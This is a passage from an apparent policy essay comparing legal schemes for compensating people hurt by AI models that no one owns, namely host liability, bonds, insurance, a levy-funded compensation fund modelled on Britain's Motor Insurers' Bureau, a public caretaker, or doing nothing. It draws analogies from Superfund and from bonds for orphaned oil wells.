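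Superfund led buyers to investigate land before buying it, but also to avoid old industrial sites, many of which stood empty. Banks became nervous too after an appeals court suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) that a lender could be liable if it could influence how a borrower handled waste. Congress protected lenders who stay out of management in 1996, and in 2002 it exempted many people who had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid waste to a site. A law on AI hosts would need similar exemptions, or a volunteer who answered a few questions on a home computer could owe $1,000,000.

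The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would accept that result in principle. It argues that anyone who deploys a model, including a private person who runs an open-weight model at home, should answer for what the model does as if they had done it themselves. Its author would be more lenient with individuals. If one company runs a model on another's hardware, only the company running the model would be liable. A commenter supported exempting the hardware owner, because otherwise cloud companies would have to monitor what their customers do.

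This is a serious objection to making sellers of computing power liable for everything, but it is weaker if they are liable only when they can't name the customer. They would then need reliable billing records but would not have to read anyone's prompts. A free hub, however, earns little or nothing from an anonymous model and would probably delete it rather than risk a large claim. The rule would make more sense if it applied only to businesses that charge for running models. The patient in version B would then benefit only if such a business was involved, for example by renting processors to the volunteers.

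Another commenter predicted that people would set up limited liability companies just to absorb the liability. A host could then name one of these companies as its customer, even if it had no money, which is one reason to require the money in advance.

### A bond or insurance

A bond is money that a developer deposits before release and gets back if no valid claim arises by a certain date. With insurance, the developer pays a premium smaller than that deposit, and the insurer pays the victims. Either way, money is still available if the developer disappears.

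Both can also make developers more careful. A company with $10,000 has little reason to prevent a $1,000,000 injury, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Economists call this the "judgment-proof problem" (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not afford to pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes among small drillers then improved substantially. Those with the worst records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Large drillers, which already had assets to lose, broke the water protection rules about as often as before.

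These benefits depend on the size of the bond, because a company that can recover only a tiny bond has little reason to pay for an expensive clean-up. The Bureau of Land Management requires bonds from companies that drill on US federal land. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the bureau held an average of $2,122 per well in 2018, and 84% of the bonds it could link to wells were probably too small. The minimum amounts had not changed since the 1950s and 1960s. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a campaign group, puts the average clean-up cost at $71,000 per well, so the average bond covered about 3% of it. ProPublica found a similar gap in the 15 main oil-producing states, which held $2.7 billion in bonds against expected costs of $151.3 billion.

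In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. It later gave companies until June 2027 to meet the statewide minimum, according to its *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*. In June 2026 it proposed going back to the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that officials can still demand more from risky companies. The bureau estimates that companies would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year while the bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million, according to *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* by the campaign group WORC. The estimate also includes 1,440 to 2,400 days of environmental harm from unplugged wells, but gives no dollar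 value for it. GAO also heard from several Native American tribes that higher bonds might discourage companies from leasing their land.

The DAO would face the same problem. If its members could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up $1,000,000 would cost them $100,000 a year, half its treasury. Insurance could be much cheaper. If the chance of a $1,000,000 claim were 1% a year, the premium would have to cover $10,000 a year in expected claims, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. But an insurer would want to know who made the model and how they tested it. A bond requires neither, so the law could offer that option to developers who refuse to give a name.

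A smart contract could hold the bond so that the DAO's members couldn't vote to withdraw it early. But a program can't judge whether a dose was wrong or whether it hurt anyone, so people must decide the claim. Suppose the contract gives keys to a panel of three experts. The patient sends the panel the conversation with the model, medical records and proof of the loss. The contract then blocks any refund to the DAO, whose members have 30 days to dispute the claim. The panel decides whether the model probably caused the injury and how much the patient lost. When two of the three experts sign, the contract pays the patient. If either side appeals, an arbitrator with another key can replace the panel's decision.

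A bond in the DAO's own token would lose value as soon as news of the injury spread, so the money should be in dollars or a stablecoin. If five patients each claimed $1,000,000 from a $1,000,000 bond, a contract that paid claims as they came in would give everything to the first, while one that waited until a deadline could give each $200,000. Members might invent a patient to get their money back. The experts could also die or lose their keys, so somebody must be able to replace them, which means the contract can't be entirely beyond human control.

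The bond amount is difficult to set because a model can be copied for free. A popular model can give the same wrong dose to thousands of people, whereas an oil well can pollute only its surroundings. Most volunteers could not afford a bond large enough to cover that harm. Lawmakers could charge businesses according to how many people use the model through them and exempt small noncommercial releases, but patients harmed by an exempt model would need another source of compensation.

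### A compensation fund

The British system for hit-and-run accidents addresses almost the same problem. Drivers in the UK must have insurance, and every motor insurer must contribute to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which pays the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. In *Cameron*, the Supreme Court would not let the victim sue an untraced driver as a person unknown, but the victim could have claimed from the MIB.

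Under the MIB's *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), the bureau investigates each claim at its own expense. If the unknown driver would probably have been liable, it pays what a court would have awarded, except for losses the victim can recover from someone else. It covers property damage only if somebody was seriously injured, for example badly enough to need two nights in hospital, and it deducts the first £400. According to Moore Barlow's *What happens if you are injured by an untraced driver?*, a victim who disagrees with the decision can take it to arbitration.

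The fund has reliable money because the MIB sets its levy each year to cover the claims it expects to pay. The MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records 14,712 new hit-and-run claims and 8,206 over uninsured drivers. That year, the MIB settled the claims of more than 34,000 people, paid them over £400 million and collected a levy of £506.6 million. By the end of the year, claims took an average of 271 days. Queensland, Australia, has a similar levy for victims who can't identify the vehicle that hit them. They claim from a body called the Nominal Defendant, whose finances were strong enough for the state to reduce the levy for 2025–26, according to the regulator, MAIC.

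Careful drivers unfairly pay for careless ones. The MIB recovered only £17.8 million in 2024, about 3.5% of the levy, and part of that came from its counterparts abroad. A driver who escapes pays nothing, so the fund does little to deter anyone. The MIB tries to make up for this by helping police find uninsured cars and writing to owners suspected of having no insurance. In 2024 it helped send 961,844 letters, after which 627,053 people corrected their insurance. The MIB's *Business Plan 2026* says uninsured claims have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000, although progress has stalled. The MIB also wants the right to recover money from manufacturers when a fault in a self-driving car causes a crash.

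Superfund's money was less secure. Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income originally supported its trust fund, but Congress let them expire at the end of 1995. The fund's balance fell from about $5 billion in 1997 to less than $200 million in 2009, and general taxpayers covered most of the clean-up that no polluter paid for. Congress didn't bring back the chemical tax until 2021 or the oil tax until 2022.

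A fund for AI injuries could collect a levy from companies that host models. Suppose these companies earn $400 million a year and pay 0.5% of it:

$400,000,000 × 0.005 = $2,000,000.

Each patient in version B has a shortfall of $800,000, so the fund could cover 2.5 shortfalls a year before expenses. The MIB budgets about 8.5% of its 2026 levy for operating expenses and terrorism reinsurance. If the fund spent the same share on expenses, it could cover about 2.3 shortfalls a year.

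If claims were ten times as frequent, the fund would face 25 shortfalls a year, totaling $20 million. With only $2 million, it could pay each patient $80,000, and a patient who also received the DAO's $200,000 would recover 28% of the loss. Paying everyone in full would require raising the levy to 5%. If half the hosting business then moved abroad to avoid it, the remaining companies would have to pay 10%. An annual adjustment like the MIB's would keep the fund solvent when claims grow slowly, but the fund might not survive a single fault that injures hundreds of people at once. Lawmakers could cap each payment or have the government cover extreme losses.

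An AI fund would also find it harder to decide who deserves payment. A crash leaves damage that investigators can examine, and most people know how a careful driver behaves. Nobody may know whether an anonymous uploader tested a model, and a dishonest claimant could edit a screenshot of its answer. The fund could therefore judge whether the answer was unsafe rather than whether the uploader was careless, and require some record from the host. A lower levy for hosts that checked models and kept good records would also give them a reason to be careful, which a flat percentage of revenue would not.

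The Product Liability Directive allows EU member states to set up such a fund, but it would help the patient in version B only if it covered free models.

### A public or nonprofit caretaker

A law could let a public agency or approved charity act as caretaker for a model when it has a serious fault and nobody responsible for it answers within 30 days. The caretaker could take over the model's page on a hub, publish a corrected version, and order commercial hosts to install it or stop running the old one. Debian and PyPI already transfer abandoned software in a similar way. Taxes or a levy on hosts would fund this work.

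American governments pay to plug oil and gas wells that have no owner to hold responsible. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) defines an orphan well as a documented one "without a responsible party or owner" that still needs adequate plugging. In 2021 Congress provided $4.677 billion for these wells. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the department had distributed about $1.85 billion by the end of September 2025, and states had plugged 10,257 wells by June 2025.

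The program has far too little money. The department's report cites more than 141,000 documented orphan wells and an estimated 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented ones, although the National Academies put the documented number lower, at just under 118,000. Plugging 141,000 wells would cost about $21 billion at the average of $150,000 per well that the nonprofit Well Done Foundation gives in S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (2026). The Trump administration also froze the money for a time and then released it slowly. In May 2026 Texas had a record 12,345 orphan wells, despite plugging dozens a month. The foundation has plugged more than 120 wells since 2019, which helps people nearby but barely changes the national total.

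Correcting a model should be much cheaper. Correcting Covenant-72B's dosing advice would cost about $6,700 if a pharmacist charged $100 an hour to check the answers, since retraining costs almost nothing. The caretaker couldn't correct private copies of the old version, but the correction would help everyone who relied on the hub's default version or a commercial host.

Some developers might walk away sooner if they knew somebody else would clean up after them. The caretaker could discourage this by billing any developer it identified. People might also fear giving a government agency the power to rewrite a popular model's answers, since it could remove political criticism as easily as a wrong dose. The law could limit the agency to specific safety faults, make it publish every change, and let users challenge its decisions in court. A nonprofit would raise fewer fears of censorship, but it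 would need protection from lawsuits over faults it did not cause. In 2024 Congress created a pilot program that gives some protection of this kind to volunteers who clean up abandoned mines.

### Leaving the loss with users

Lawmakers could also do nothing. A user who chooses a free model from strangers could have paid for one from a company, and might choose more carefully if nobody promised compensation. Many injured people already have health insurance or public health care, and New Zealand pays for most accidental injuries no matter who caused them. Ownerless models may also injure too few people to justify a new fund or agency.

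Liability could also discourage useful systems. The forum post on no-fault liability accepts that chatbots have almost certainly emotionally supported far more people than they have harmed. A commenter worried that companies made to answer for everything would avoid risks at the expense of these benefits.

These are good reasons to leave small losses with the victims. They are less persuasive when a patient loses $1,000,000 after a mistake that few patients could have noticed. In version B, the patient may not even have known that no company was responsible. Other victims, such as the girls in fake nude images, never chose to use the system. Spreading the loss can also be cheap. If the DAO's model had a million users, covering the $800,000 shortfall would cost each of them 80 cents.

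The MIB's rules offer a reasonable compromise, since they cover injuries much more generously than damaged property.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Compensation | Deterrence | Power to correct | Burden on volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Only what that person can pay | Good among people who give their names | A contact, who may not control the model | Less privacy and more risk of a lawsuit |
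| Liable hosts | Good if a solvent business runs the model | Strong, but hosts may reject harmless models too | Each host, on its own machines | Heavy without an exemption |
| Bond or insurance | Up to the amount deposited or insured | Strong if the amount matches the risk | None | Heavy if volunteers must pay |
| Compensation fund | The most dependable, if the levy follows claims | Weak with a flat levy | None | Light if only businesses pay |
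| Caretaker | None | Weak, and possibly harmful | The widest, but not over private copies | Light |
| Loss stays with users | Only from the victim's own insurance or public benefits | Makes users careful, but not developers | None | None |

A compensation fund would do the most for the patient in version B, but the MIB's success depends partly on the insurance that British drivers must buy. In 2025 motor insurers paid £11.9 billion in claims, according to the ABI's *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists*. The MIB's levy that year was only about 4.5% of that amount, because ordinary insurance covered most accidents. An AI fund without compulsory insurance would have to pay for harm caused by careless businesses as well as missing developers, and would need a much larger levy.

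Combining the proposals would also make them easier to enforce. In 2026 the MIB planned to test a service that lets local councils check whether a vehicle is insured before they license it as a taxi, and alerts them if the policy lapses. A hub could check a commercial model's insurance in the same way and stop offering the model if the policy lapsed.
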